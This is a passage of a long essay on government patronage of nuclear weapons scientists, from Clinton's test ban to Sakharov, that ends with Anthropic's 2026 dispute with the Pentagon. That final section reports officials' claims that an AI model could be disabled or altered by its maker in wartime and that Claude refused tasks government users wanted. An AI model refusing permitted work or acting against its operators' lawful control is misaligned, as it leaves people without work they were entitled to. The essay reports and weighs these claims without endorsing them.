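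Clinton then had to decide what kind of treaty to seek. Some Pentagon officials wanted one that allowed tests of up to 500 tons, about a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Such tests would let designers study the start of boosting, in which a little fusion gas inside a fission bomb causes more of the bomb's fuel to fission. Ageing might affect this process, and a warhead that failed to boost might be too weak to ignite its fusion stage.

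The Energy Department asked the JASON group of defence scientists to study nuclear testing. Sidney Drell chaired the study, and its members included veteran weapons designers from Los Alamos and Livermore. *Nuclear Testing* (1995) concluded that the country could have high confidence in its existing weapons, based on 50 years of experience and more than 1,000 tests. It found that 500-ton tests would help only if they continued for many years, which would defeat the purpose of a ban. The group said its confidence depended on a strong programme of inspection, experiments and rebuilding, and on avoiding unnecessary changes to proven designs.

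On 11 August 1995 Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, however small. He said the laboratory directors had assured him they could maintain the weapons without tests through "stockpile stewardship". This programme would use supercomputers to simulate explosions, X-ray machines to photograph mock warheads as they imploded, and lasers to create some of the conditions inside a bomb.

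The laboratories got a great deal in return for this assurance:

- The administration planned to spend about $4 billion a year on stewardship for a decade. By the end of the 1990s, the annual budget had reached about $4.5 billion.
- Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that the government then expected to cost a little over $1 billion. It eventually cost about $3.5 billion.
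- In September 1995 Clinton decided to keep all three weapons laboratories. Earlier that year an outside panel had recommended moving Livermore's weapons design work to Los Alamos.
- The president would consider withdrawing from the treaty if the secretaries of defense and energy, advised by the laboratory directors, could no longer certify an essential type of weapon.

The last item made the directors' influence formal. Their doubts about the stockpile, which other officials had cited in 1978, could now become grounds for leaving a treaty. Like the safeguards of 1963, these terms protected the laboratories' work in exchange for limits on testing. Stephen Schwartz, who edited a history of the cost of nuclear weapons, calculated that stewardship would cost more per year than the government had spent on comparable work in an average Cold War year.

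Clinton's funding only partly explains why the directors consented to the test ban. They had less to bargain with than in 1978, because Congress had already stopped their tests, and without a deal they might have had neither tests nor money. The Soviet Union had also collapsed, and computers had improved greatly. The weapons did need more study if they couldn't be tested, but the Energy Department also had a good political reason to fund the laboratories generously, since the Senate was unlikely to approve a treaty that the directors opposed.

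The laboratories have since gone more than 30 years without a nuclear explosive test, and have continued to conclude in their annual assessments that they do not technically need one. Some analysts still say the weapons have become less reliable. Given this record, the directors' 1978 warnings look exaggerated for a ban of three or five years. The record is weaker evidence about the permanent ban Carter first wanted, because he had promised a safeguards programme but had not committed money on anything like this scale.

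Teller was 87 when Clinton made his announcement and held no office that gave him a say in it. His influence had depended on finding a president who wanted to hear him, and was far weaker under Carter than under Reagan. The laboratories had thousands of employees, senators who wanted to protect jobs in New Mexico and California, and a certificate that only they could provide. These kept them influential both under presidents who wanted a test ban and under Reagan, who ended negotiations on one in July 1982. DeWitt put Livermore's proposed budget for 1984 at $584 million and its staff at more than 7,000, and neither depended on whether the X-ray laser worked.

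Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996. The Senate rejected it three years later, but the United States did not resume testing, and Congress kept funding stockpile stewardship.

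## Whether government patronage selects for advisers who want more

Stockpile stewardship does not fit neatly with the idea that governments reward scientists who ask for more weapons. Clinton wanted a test ban, and he funded the laboratories generously in return for their agreement that they could work under one. The idea fits other cases much better, since Teller got a laboratory and Oppenheimer lost his clearance.

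Government patronage selects for advisers who want more weapons if their advice makes them more likely to be hired, kept or funded than equally able advisers of the same period who want fewer. A weaker claim is that patrons prefer advisers who agree with them. Under either claim, advisers who want more weapons should do better when the patron also wants more, as the AEC, the Air Force and the Joint Committee usually did. When the patron wants restraint, they should still do better under the first claim but worse under the second, so the best evidence comes from presidents who wanted to stop nuclear testing.

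### Four mechanisms

An advisory system could fill up with expansion advisers in four ways:

- **Choosing:** Officials appoint people who already agree with them, as Trevor Gardner largely did for the missile committee of 1953.
- **Dropping:** Officials get rid of people who disagree, as the AEC did with Oppenheimer.
- **Conversion:** Advisers change their minds in post, because of new colleagues, secret information or a need to justify their own work.
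- **Budgets:** A laboratory's income depends on one answer, so whoever directs it has a reason to give that answer.

Strictly speaking, officials select advisers only by choosing or dropping them. The distinction matters for improving advice. Fixed terms of office would protect critics whom officials wanted to drop, but would not keep advisers from being converted while they served. Replacing a laboratory's director would not help much if the next director had to defend the same budget.

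### An invented example

Imagine 100 advisers, half of whom favour expansion and half restraint. Nobody changes his mind, and the government appoints no replacements. Each year 95 per cent of the expansion advisers stay, but only 85 per cent of the restraint advisers do. After ten years the numbers are:

expansion: 50 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 30

restraint: 50 × 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 10

Expansion advisers now make up 75 per cent of those who remain. In any single year the difference might have looked like ordinary turnover.

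Now suppose that nobody leaves, but each year 6.7 per cent of the remaining advisers who favour restraint come to favour expansion. After ten years, about 25 (50 × 0.933¹⁰) still favour restraint and 75 favour expansion. The share favouring expansion is again 75 per cent, but this time it rose because 25 people changed their minds, whereas in the first case 60 people left and nobody changed their mind. A historian could tell the two cases apart by counting the advisers, but if the government had replaced those who left, the historian would have to follow individual careers.

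Replacements make choosing and dropping hard to tell apart as well. Suppose the government keeps all 100 places filled. If it loses 5 per cent of expansion advisers and 15 per cent of restraint advisers each year, and splits new appointments evenly, the expansion share *e* changes each year according to

next year's *e* = 0.9*e* + 0.075

If the committee loses 10 per cent of both groups each year but gives three quarters of new appointments to expansion advisers, their share follows the same equation as before, reaching about 66 per cent after ten years and levelling off at 75 per cent. A historian who knew only the balance of opinion on a committee could not tell whether officials had pushed critics out or appointed fewer of them.

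### What scholars have argued

In *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1962), Robert Gilpin studied the conflict among scientists while it was still going on. He divided them into three schools, which the Federation of American Scientists lists as control, finite containment and infinite containment. The control school put international control of atomic energy first. The finite containment school wanted to contain the Soviet Union but thought agreements such as a test ban could help. The infinite containment school, which included Teller, wanted the United States to keep improving its weapons for as long as the Soviet threat lasted.

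In Gilpin's account, as Kirkus Reviews (1962) summarised it, most American scientists wanted international control in 1945, and the larger group later reluctantly accepted nuclear armament because of Russian expansion. This was a kind of conversion, but Soviet behaviour, rather than patronage, caused it.

If officials choose advisers for their views, many of the people they reject will never hold a post, and a history of insiders will mostly miss them. Gilpin's critics raised this problem. Davidon, in *Blind to Reality*, complained that Gilpin had put Linus Pauling, the physicist Leo Szilard and whole organisations into the control school so that he could dismiss them without analysis. Davidon also doubted that scientists had become "full partners" in nuclear policy. Another review, *Mixing Science with Politics*, objected that Gilpin had presented his own political preferences as objective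 truth and had failed to make the good case for scientists who supported a test ban.

Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser in the 1960s, blamed the laboratories in an article for *The Times* of London, reprinted in the newsletter of Pugwash (1980), an international organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament. He wrote that new weapons usually began when a technician thought of a new or better warhead. The warhead then needed a new missile, and the missile a new system around it. In his view, military chiefs mostly passed on what the laboratories wanted. If he was right, it hardly mattered whom presidents chose as science advisers, and he called their struggle "a lost cause from the start".

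Teller's promise of a light warhead for Polaris fits this account well. But by 1958 the demand was coming from the military as well as from scientists. Norris Bradbury complained that year that the military had begun telling Los Alamos what size, weight and yield its bombs should have.

Zuckerman also quoted Harold Brown, the former Livermore director who was then secretary of defense. Brown had written that the higher civilian defence officials rose, the more they concluded that "we must seek national security through other than strictly military means". If he was right, officials whose views changed in office moved towards restraint. York's career fits this pattern but Strauss's does not, and Brown was giving his impression without counting cases.

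Historians have since paid more attention to presidents. According to Hamblin (2010), in *Science and Technology for Every Man, Woman, and Child*, Gregg Herken's *Cardinal Choices*, a 1992 history of presidential science advice, was criticised for portraying scientists too simply as people who told the truth to those in power. That kind of history emphasises the dropping of advisers, because its main question is why politicians stopped listening.

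In *Living in the shadow of Sputnik*, Zuoyue Wang (2007) argued that Eisenhower consciously chose between two groups of scientists in late 1957. Teller wanted to massively accelerate work on thermonuclear weapons. Rabi told Eisenhower that the United States was still ahead overall and should respond to Sputnik with more money for basic research and science education. Teller's militaristic language dismayed Eisenhower, who brought Killian and PSAC into the White House.

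The best single piece of evidence against the strong claim that patronage selects for advisers who want more is Eisenhower's choice of science advisers. After Sputnik frightened much of the country, he gave the new advisory offices to scientists who were cautious about weapons. Wang thought the members of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) shared a "technological skepticism", a doubt about technology for its own sake, which suited a president who disliked large defence budgets. Hamblin notes that it suited later presidents much less, and that Wang dated the committee's decline from Kennedy's time. PSAC did want more money for universities, however, and helped raise their federal funding from $127 million in 1957 to $564 million in 1964.

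Benjamin Greene thought a different kind of selection had operated before 1957, when Strauss's AEC largely controlled which experts Eisenhower heard. Greene (2006) concluded in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963* that Eisenhower strongly wanted a test ban, which much recent scholarship had doubted. Greene (2015) argued in *Captive of a Scientific-Technological Elite* that a small group inside the administration had monopolised the technical conclusions and held him back.

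Greene's argument is strongest on facts that Eisenhower could not check, such as how little fallout a "clean" bomb would produce. It is weaker on policy, because Eisenhower overruled Strauss in August 1957 on how long a testing suspension should last. The Soviets still rejected Eisenhower's terms.

### The careers compared

The table scores eleven careers from 0 to 2 on each measure of influence, at their highest point after 1949.

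- **Office:** 2 is a full-time government post and 1 is a regular seat on an advisory body.
- **Access:** 2 is repeated contact with a president and 1 is occasional contact, or contact mainly with lower officials.
- **Resources:** 2 is control of a laboratory or agency and 1 is a share of control.
- **Decisions:** 2 means that a decision would probably have come out differently, or at least a year later, without the adviser, and 1 means that he contributed along with others.

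Strauss was an official rather than a scientist, but he belongs in the comparison because he helped decide which scientists presidents heard.

| Adviser | Main advice | Office | Access | Resources | Decisions | Main decision affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teller | Expansion | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Polaris warhead |
| Lawrence | Expansion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Livermore's site and timing |
| Von Neumann | Expansion | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Atlas missile |
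| Strauss | Expansion | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Oppenheimer's exclusion |
| Oppenheimer | Restraint on the Super | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Delay of the Super |
| Rabi | Restraint | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1958 testing halt |
| Bethe | Restraint | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1958 testing halt |
| Killian | Restraint on testing | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1958 testing halt |
| Kistiakowsky | Restraint on testing | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Atlas, as a committee member |
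| Wiesner | Restraint | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Cancellation of the nuclear aircraft |
| York | Expansion, then restraint | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | The Army's removal from space work |

These scores are rough judgements, and many could reasonably be a point higher or lower. Those who advised restraint score slightly higher on average for office and access, but changing one or two scores could reverse this. Killian, Kistiakowsky and Wiesner all served as the president's science adviser, while Lawrence had great influence without a regular government post.

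The two groups differ much more clearly in their resources. All four advisers who favored expansion controlled a laboratory or agency or had a share in one. Of the seven who advised restraint, only York did. He first got a laboratory while he still wanted more weapons, but he remains an exception because he took charge of Pentagon research after coming to support a test ban.

A simple reason for this difference is that new weapons need people to build them, so a government that wants one can offer a sympathetic scientist a laboratory. A government that wants fewer weapons can offer a committee seat or a White House office, but it doesn't need a comparable laboratory.

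The expansion advisers also score higher on decisions, but this comparison is less reliable. A missile that exists is good evidence that somebody's advice had an effect, while it is harder to show that an adviser's opposition stopped a weapon from being built.

The individual careers give only limited support to the idea that the government drops advisers who oppose expansion. The government expelled Oppenheimer, but Rabi, who had also opposed the Super, succeeded him as GAC chairman. Strauss, who favored expansion, left the AEC in 1958 after a long public quarrel with a senator. Nixon's abolition of PSAC is a better example, but by then its members were giving him unwanted advice on several subjects, including a civilian airliner.

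There is even less evidence that American advisers converted to expansion, and York moved the other way.

John Foster's advice may have followed policy. Zuckerman wrote that Foster was among the advisers who told Johnson in 1967 that a defence against Soviet missiles would not work and that he should not deploy it. Two years later Foster was defending Nixon's Safeguard system. But Zuckerman does not claim to have been at the 1967 meeting, and Safeguard was a different system, so Foster may not have contradicted himself.

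The evidence for the influence of budgets is stronger. The serving laboratory directors told Carter that the stockpile needed tests, while Bradbury, by then retired, told him that it did not. Their successors accepted Clinton's test ban, which came with generous funding. Bradbury had supported the 1963 treaty while still a director, but it let his laboratory keep testing underground. The directors may still have been sincere, since people who run a laboratory can easily come to believe that the country needs its work.

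The American careers support the weaker claim that patrons chose and dropped advisers according to their own aims, and some patrons wanted restraint. The bias towards more weapons was strongest where an adviser's laboratory depended on building or testing them.

### Andrei Sakharov and the Soviet government

Unlike American scientists, Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, could not take his case to an independent legislature.

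Sakharov joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948 without being asked for his consent. That autumn he refused to join the Communist Party and told a security general that he condemned its mass arrests. According to the online biography *Chapter 3. «The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, the authorities left him alone because the project needed him. After the first Soviet thermonuclear test in 1953, he became the youngest member of the Academy of Sciences, at 32, and received a large cash prize, a car and a country house.

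Sakharov's memoirs describe something close to conversion. When Stalin died in 1953, Sakharov mourned him despite knowing about many of his crimes. He later explained that he had put so much of himself into the work that he needed to create "an illusory world" to justify himself. But his views later changed despite the state's rewards. A test in 1955 killed a soldier and a young girl. That evening, Sakharov made a toast hoping that the bombs would never explode over cities, and the officer in charge mocked it. Sakharov said this mockery completely altered his thinking.

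The Soviet government welcomed or rejected Sakharov's advice depending on what it wanted at the time. In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, asked him to write an article against the American clean bomb. Sakharov calculated that the radioactive carbon from a one-megaton clean bomb would kill 6,600 people over 8,000 years, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. In 1958, while the Soviet Union was observing its own suspension of tests, Khrushchev personally approved a popular article by Sakharov on the dangers of testing, and the government published it in a magazine for foreign readers.

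By September, only months after the Soviet government had approved Sakharov's arguments against testing, Khrushchev wanted to test again. Sakharov proposed waiting at least a year, redesigning the new devices so that the armed forces could use them untested, and putting more money into computers and small experiments. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) matches these ideas with parts of the stewardship programme that the United States adopted in the 1990s. Kurchatov largely agreed and flew to the Crimea to persuade Khrushchev, who refused. Sakharov heard that Kurchatov never regained Khrushchev's trust.

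In July 1961 Sakharov was the only scientist who openly objected when Khrushchev announced that tests would resume. Khrushchev lectured him for at least half an hour and told him to make bombs and leave politics to politicians. According to von Hippel (2017), Khrushchev also said the tests would show the United States that it could not intimidate the Soviet Union. Sakharov obeyed and directed work on the largest bomb ever exploded, though he halved its planned yield of more than 100 megatons to reduce harm from fallout. The next year he tried desperately but failed to stop another test that he thought was technically unnecessary.

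The American Institute of Physics credits Sakharov with finally convincing Soviet leaders to accept the limited test ban of 1963. That is probably too much credit, since the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says more cautiously that his concern contributed to the decision. He stayed at the weapons laboratory partly because he thought his presence might be decisive in some future crisis.

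Sakharov kept his post for ten years after the Soviet government first rejected his advice on testing. In 1967 he sent Soviet leaders a secret memorandum urging them to accept an American proposal to halt missile defences, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility*. They refused to let him publish an article about it but did not dismiss him. They banned him from military research only in 1968, after foreign newspapers printed his essay on nuclear war and intellectual freedom.

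The Soviet government therefore tolerated Sakharov's dissent while it stayed secret. Oppenheimer had also given his most unwelcome advice in secret, yet he lost his clearance. One likely explanation is that a government has more reason to tolerate a critic it cannot easily replace. The Soviets still needed Sakharov's designs in 1961, while the AEC had hardly consulted Oppenheimer after 1952.

### Solly Zuckerman and the British government

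Zuckerman did not design bombs, but he too remained an adviser for years. He wrote in *Star Wars in a nuclear world* that he advised the defence ministry and other parts of the government on science from 1960 to 1971, and that he had concluded at the start of this work that more nuclear weapons would not make either side safer.

His doubts came partly from war games about fighting in Europe. In a typical game, he told the Boston broadcaster WGBH, one side fired a few nuclear artillery shells or dropped a few bombs, and the other replied in kind. Soon the fighting devastated the whole region, and the battle either stopped or escalated. He said he knew of no such game that showed either side could win by using nuclear weapons. In his *Times* article, he wrote that European villages were no further apart than the radius of effect of a small nuclear weapon.

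Maguire (2007), in *Scientific Dissent Amid the U.K. Government's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, treats Zuckerman as a key figure in that dissent. The British government kept him as an adviser for eleven years, which is hard to explain if it simply dropped advisers who disagreed. But Britain also kept its nuclear weapons. Like Wiesner, Zuckerman had an official position and access to leaders but could not persuade his government to give up the policy he doubted.

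British scientists may also have kept their positions partly by staying quiet in public. *British Scientists and the Bomb* examines three decisions on nuclear weapons and civil defence that the government had taken by August 1980. It finds that scientists took almost no part in public discussion of them until at least the spring of 1981, and argues that similar decisions in the United States would have provoked a substantial response. Zuckerman was an exception, but he published his *Times* article years after leaving his post.

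### Rival explanations

Advisers who favored expansion owed much of what they gained to Soviet actions. Hacker notes that Lawrence's laboratory, though interested, largely disappeared from weapons research after the war because nothing seemed to suit its skill with accelerators. The 1949 Soviet test created demand for something the laboratory could offer. If the government had picked Lawrence only for his opinions, it could have done so earlier.

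But different presidents and agencies drew different conclusions from Soviet successes, so those successes don't explain which scientists benefited. The Soviet test in 1949 helped Lawrence and Teller, while Sputnik in 1957 helped Killian and Rabi as well as the missile builders.

Wolfgang Panofsky, who had chaired Kennedy's study of nuclear testing, attributed the arms build-up to political leaders instead. In *Science, technology and the arms race*, Panofsky (1981) argued that it continued because the superpowers used nuclear weapons mainly as political tools. If he was right, advisers who wanted more weapons prospered because leaders already had uses for the weapons, and replacing the advisers would have changed little. The missile force of the 1960s fits this explanation, since Kennedy's government chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles against his science adviser's advice.

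Divided government also matters, because an American scientist whom one office ignored could try another. The Joint Committee helped Teller and Lawrence see Eisenhower in 1957. Eisenhower also took advice from people he disagreed with. When Rabi discussed a halt to testing with him that October, Eisenhower said he had always felt that the delay over the hydrogen bomb "could have been fatal to us", according to the State Department. Rabi had argued against that bomb in 1949, but Eisenhower still took his new proposal seriously.

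Scientists with very different views could find support because the government contained many possible patrons. This weakens the claim that the government as a whole selected for any particular view. But the differences among patrons help explain the gap in resources. Those who controlled laboratories and weapons budgets usually wanted more weapons, while the State Department and the president's science advisers had no laboratories to give.

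Personality affected individual careers. Teller was unusually persistent, Lawrence made friends easily among officers and politicians, and Oppenheimer humiliated Strauss in public. York wrote, in a passage Zuckerman quoted, that most of the arms race's main promoters got much of their self-esteem from what they believed was "an essential – even a holy – cause". People like that may keep lobbying after others have gone back to their research, and so gain influence even if officials have no preference for their views. But personality can't explain why Teller did so much better under Reagan than under Carter, or why Wiesner's friendship with Kennedy did not lead to a smaller missile force.

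The eleven careers are also a poor sample, because historians remember people who had great influence or lost it dramatically. Suppose a government has 100 advisers who urge restraint and expels five of them. If historians write about all five but only ten of the others, a third of the advisers they write about will have been expelled, although the government expelled only 5 per cent.

*Containing science*, a study of scientists who challenged nuclear weapons, includes Pauling and Eugene Rabinowitch, who worked outside government, as well as Bethe, Kistiakowsky and Wiesner, who worked inside it. A table of insiders leaves out people like Pauling. If officials avoided them because of their views, the table also leaves out some of the strongest evidence that officials chose advisers for their views.

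A better test would follow every member of the GAC, PSAC and their panels from the day of appointment, and include the candidates whom officials considered and rejected. Rejections are the hardest to find, because officials seldom have to explain why they did not appoint someone. Nixon's withdrawal of an offer to Franklin Long, a critic of missile defence, is one of the few rejections in these careers for which the reason is known.

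## AI developers who seek influence with governments, 2023 to 2026

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, from its supply chain. The lawsuits that followed made public the emails and memoranda in which officials explained the decision at length. Anthropic is a frontier AI developer, meaning that it builds the most capable AI models of its time, and it justifies building them partly by the influence this gives it over how companies and governments handle the technology. Its dispute with the Pentagon is therefore a recent test of whether someone who asks a government for limits can stay influential.

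### The argument for a seat at the table

The argument begins with the belief that somebody will soon build very powerful AI whatever any one company does. Anthropic called its work a calculated bet in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its models should behave. It argued that if the technology is coming anyway, cautious developers should be among the leaders. Senator McMahon reasoned similarly in 1949 about the Soviets and the hydrogen bomb.

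A company could accept this and still stay out, so proponents also argue that outsiders cannot do enough. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote in its *Charter* (2018) that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some serious dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study those dangers.

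According to Anthropic's constitution, commercial success lets the company pay for research and affect policy and industry norms. Building leading models plausibly does bring influence, since officials who want to know what the newest models can do have few people to ask besides their developers. Weapons scientists owed much of their access to presidents to similar knowledge of weapons.

The good Anthropic does with its influence must also outweigh the harm it does by speeding up the race. The company acknowledged this risk in *Core Views* and said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. But selling a leading model gives rivals a reason to hurry even if the company publishes nothing, and nobody can observe how fast they would have moved without it.

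Finally, governments have to keep listening when the company asks for something they do not want. Officials may listen only when they already agree, even if the company builds excellent models and gives good advice.

### The objection from the nuclear record

Skolnikoff and Brooks, who studied the end of Nixon's science committee, thought a president would ignore and probably destroy an advisory body with political power of its own. Their warning applies even more to a frontier AI developer than to a committee of professors, because the developer has money, customers and a public audience. Critics of the missile defence debate warned that advisers who keep quiet to protect their influence may end up with less of it. An AI company could likewise keep its access to government for years but have little influence because it never asks for anything difficult.

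Proponents of seeking influence can answer with examples from the same record. Eisenhower gave White House posts to scientists who wanted to stop nuclear tests, Rabi chaired the GAC after opposing the hydrogen bomb, and Sakharov kept his post for a decade after Khrushchev first rejected his advice on testing. But Eisenhower already wanted a test ban, and the Soviet government needed Sakharov's designs. These cases suggest that a developer can safely give unwelcome advice when somebody powerful agrees with it, or when the government cannot easily replace what the developer supplies.

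Anthropic gave another reply in its constitution, which says the company must be willing to give up commercial success when its mission requires it. On this view, a position of influence is worth having even if the company can use it only once to refuse something important.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to build superhuman AI without causing human extinction, and that governments should stop everyone from trying. If they are right, access to officials could not make up for helping to build such AI. The careers of weapons scientists cannot settle whether it can be built safely, but they do help show how much access is worth.

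### The contract and the two refused uses

By 2025 Anthropic had much of the government access predicted in the argument. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August Anthropic agreed to supply a government version of Claude to all three branches of the federal government.

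The Pentagon's users had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. These two limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude and could not enforce the limits technically.

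In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing wider use of Claude, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth required a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave technical and political reasons for refusing. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, where a mistake could be very serious. On surveillance, he argued that existing law had not been written to address what AI made possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The GAC had also combined technical and moral objections in 1949.

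Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed only about legal uses that Anthropic considered unsafe or wrong. A Pentagon spokesman said publicly in February that the department wanted neither of the two uses Anthropic had refused. If so, they disagreed mainly about who should decide which uses to allow.

Hegseth put this to Amodei directly on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over its decisions. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national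 security and the second that it was essential to it.

### The February directives

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out its products.

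A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of arrogance and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, signed a memorandum calling the risk from Anthropic unacceptable. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk the next day, under two different laws. Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk* reported that no American company had received the label before. It added that, according to several American media outlets, the military had used Claude in its attack on Iran the previous weekend and was still using it. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that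 they were "very close".

Michael's memorandum contains most of the government's case. He argued that an AI model is a "black box" that its maker could disable or alter during a war, and that Anthropic's attitude had made this risk intolerable. He said Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon before the directives that the company had no objection.

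The Pentagon had a reasonable point about control. A commander cannot wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of a battle, and voters can remove a president but not the head of a private company. One official told Thubron, in *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*, that a vendor must not "insert itself into the chain of command". This was a good reason to stop buying Claude, but a much weaker one for forbidding a company that makes lorries for the army to use Claude in its accounts department.

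Amodei suspected other motives. In a staff memo obtained by the press, he wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump, while OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, had donated a lot. He also mentioned Anthropic's support for AI regulation and its refusal to give up the two limits. Partisan loyalty may have made the reaction harsher, but it does not explain why the same administration had signed the $200 million agreement seven months earlier.

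### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In *Our Agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI listed three limits. The Pentagon would not use OpenAI's models for mass surveillance of Americans, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI would run the models on its cloud with its own safety systems, and cleared OpenAI staff would stay involved.

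Two of these limits resemble those Anthropic had just lost its contract for defending. But OpenAI's contract allowed use for all lawful purposes, and its weapons limit applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. If the Pentagon changed its policy, the limit might change too. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added more explicit language on domestic surveillance in early March.

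In his staff memorandum, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his opinion should be read with some caution. OpenAI could reply that it had obtained written limits and kept its place with the Pentagon, while Anthropic now had neither. Which company achieved more depends on what the Pentagon would do if the law allowed a use that OpenAI opposed, and no such case has become public.

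The deal also showed how quickly the Pentagon could find another supplier. Livermore had given the armed forces a similar choice of suppliers in the 1950s. Several companies now make advanced models, so a developer that refuses to allow a particular use may lose its influence with the government without preventing that use.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March because each law had its own route of appeal. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as saying that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command. Michael called her decision a disgrace and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

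The appeals court in Washington, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprinted the order, in which the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military gets AI during an active conflict. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News.

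Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August and found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. The main differences were these:

| Question | California court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What does the law cover? | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
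| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No, because it was not a hostile saboteur | Yes, because it trains restrictions into Claude, whatever its motive |
| Why did the government act? | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes | No, a chance to object afterwards was enough |
| Did the Pentagon need to go so far? | Nothing showed that it had considered milder measures | A clean break was reasonable |

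The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the law she applied, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But he held that the law before him depended on what a supplier does to its product, not on why.

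The courts also looked at different parts of the technical problem. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic could not alter, monitor or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government had by then largely dropped its claim of a secret "backdoor". Katsas was more concerned with what Anthropic did before delivery. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that training can make a model refuse certain tasks, and that Claude had more than once refused tasks that government users wanted.

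Both points can be true, since Anthropic cannot change an installed model but can shape the next one. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before they use it, and Lin noted that officials had never explained why these tests would miss a hidden restriction. Her objection is strong where testers know what to look for, but weaker if a restriction appears only in unusual wartime conditions that nobody thought to test. Refusals in ordinary use are also poor evidence of a plot. One dispute arose because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which had stricter limits, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

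Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. She thought the word "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, because it appeared alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that otherwise the government could call any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gave the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bill.

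The judges disagreed most clearly about the government's motive, which also matters most for judging whether it punishes dissent. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years while praising its work. Officials first threatened to call the company a risk only after the dispute became public, and Michael's memorandum repeatedly cited Anthropic's statements to the press. The appeals court answered that Anthropic had also campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei published his views.

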